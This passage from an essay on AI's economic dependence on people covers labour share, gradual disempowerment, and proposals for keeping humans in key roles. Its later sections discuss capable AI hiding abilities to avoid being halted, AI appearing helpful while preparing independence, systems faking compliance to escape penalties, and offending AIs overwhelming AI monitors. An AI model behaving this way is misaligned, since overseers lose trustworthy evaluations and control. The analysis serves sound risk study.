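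Kulveit and colleagues say that the share of US output that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures showing a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering workers' share again. That fall is too small to test what states do when they no longer need most people's work, but the estimate suggests that wages would be a poor warning sign.

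People's reliance on AI also makes it harder for them to withdraw their cooperation. In the invented figures that illustrated Cotra's stages of automation, switching off AI would cut output by 40% at the beginning and by 70% at parity. A threat to switch it off becomes less believable as the loss grows. Redistribution doesn't solve this problem, because a government that hands out the wealth AI produces gains leverage over citizens who no longer fund it.

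Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to ideologies. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, much as a parasite that kills its host too quickly fails to spread. If AI systems could keep an ideology alive without human followers, its harm to people would no longer limit it.

These forecasts may underestimate resistance. Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that they include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People organise and protest, and the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider organised resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Whether resistance succeeds may depend on its timing, since a strike has more effect while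 employers and governments still need the strikers.

### Where the biological comparison fails

Evolution cannot plan ahead, so a plant lineage keeps feeding its fungi for as long as this helps it reproduce, and it does not develop an alternative in order to abandon them later. An AI system that can plan could help people reliably while preparing to manage without them. Its help would therefore be weaker evidence of a lasting partnership than similar behaviour in plants or bacteria.

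Planning can also make tests of AI capabilities unreliable. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, a capable system may have reason to appear weaker, even if it does not intend to harm people. Power stations and robot factories are harder to hide than abilities, so tracking how much physical work still requires people is a useful check on capability test results.

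People can plan too, and if they expect worse terms once AI is independent, they may halt its development even when both sides could gain from continuing. A promise that AI could not break would solve this problem, but someone would have to enforce it against a system that might outthink them. Mohseni recommends making such commitments while people still have leverage, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater power.

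Dependence also develops differently in AI than in *Buchnera*, the bacterium inside aphids. *Buchnera* became more dependent as it lost genes, whereas AI developers add abilities and can copy a skill learned by one system to many others. People are more likely than AI to become dependent by losing abilities. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills before AI takes them over, because they think it soon will. Fewer people would then be able to take the work back.

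AI systems differ in their aims and owners, so they are not one species with a common interest. A group of machines that became self-sufficient could threaten other AI systems as well as people. Competition between AI systems for human workers would raise what people receive, though in Mohseni's model never above the value of their work, $1-\theta$. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with its owners, and their safety depends on how those owners treat everyone else.

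### Keeping the dependence on purpose

One reader of Understanding AI suggested banning robots that are as dexterous as people, partly to protect jobs and partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another proposed requiring repair robots to have an on-site operator, who could control up to ten of them.

The two rules would create different kinds of dependence. Under the operator rule, ten million robots would employ a million people, but the robots might be able to work without them. AI would need the operators only while someone enforced the law. A cap on the number of capable robots would make AI physically dependent on people. If AI needs the work of 30 million people and each robot does as much as three and a half of them, a cap of one million robots would leave work for 26.5 million people. The cap would have to cover specialised machines as well as humanoids,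 or companies would build robots of a different shape.

The reader who proposed the ban argued that inspectors could recognise a dexterous robot more easily than they could tell whether a robot took orders over the internet. But the ban would have to work worldwide, and it would give up much useful labour, including work that is dangerous for people.

Competition would push against any such rule. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms can automate more than is good even for themselves, because each keeps its own savings but shares the resulting loss of customers with its rivals. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and replacing a worker saves a firm $40,000 but costs the industry $60,000 in lost profit. Each firm bears only $6,000 of that loss, so all ten automate and end up poorer. Giving workers a share of profits would lead firms to automate less.

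Countries face similar pressure. If restrictions lowered a country's growth from 5% to 3% a year, its economy would be about a third smaller after 20 years than without them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in key sectors. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

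Keeping people in a few key posts would cost less than keeping millions of jobs. A few hundred people could also agree to refuse an order more easily than millions could, but an AI or its owners could more easily threaten or bribe them. One compromise is to let any one of several independent groups stop the system. If each of five groups had a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that all five would give in is about 0.03%. But if each also had a 5% chance of stopping the system by mistake in a given year, at least one would do so in about 23% of years.

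Lee would rather keep AI from controlling weapons and essential infrastructure than try to prevent hostile AI from existing. A reader objected that this would sacrifice much of AI's economic value, and that it would be cheaper to give AI the same goals as people, if that is possible. Mohseni regards AI's dependence on people as a way to gain time for aligning those goals, not as a substitute for doing so.

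Dependence also lets people decide which systems receive more resources. In Mohseni's model, AI variants that leave nothing for people will spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share of resources that considerate variants give up. If that share is 20% and monitors catch half the offenders, the penalty must be at least 40% of an offender's resources. But too large a penalty favours systems that fake compliance. In an example from Lo and Zhao, where evaluators misjudge a tenth of systems, honest compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth.

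It also matters who does the monitoring. Suppose AI systems monitor one another, at first catching half the offenders and taking 80% of the resources of those they catch. As offenders spread, fewer honest monitors remain, and once offenders make up half the population, they take over. Monitoring may therefore be a better job to reserve for people than replacing cables, if people can still recognise misbehaviour in systems more capable than themselves.
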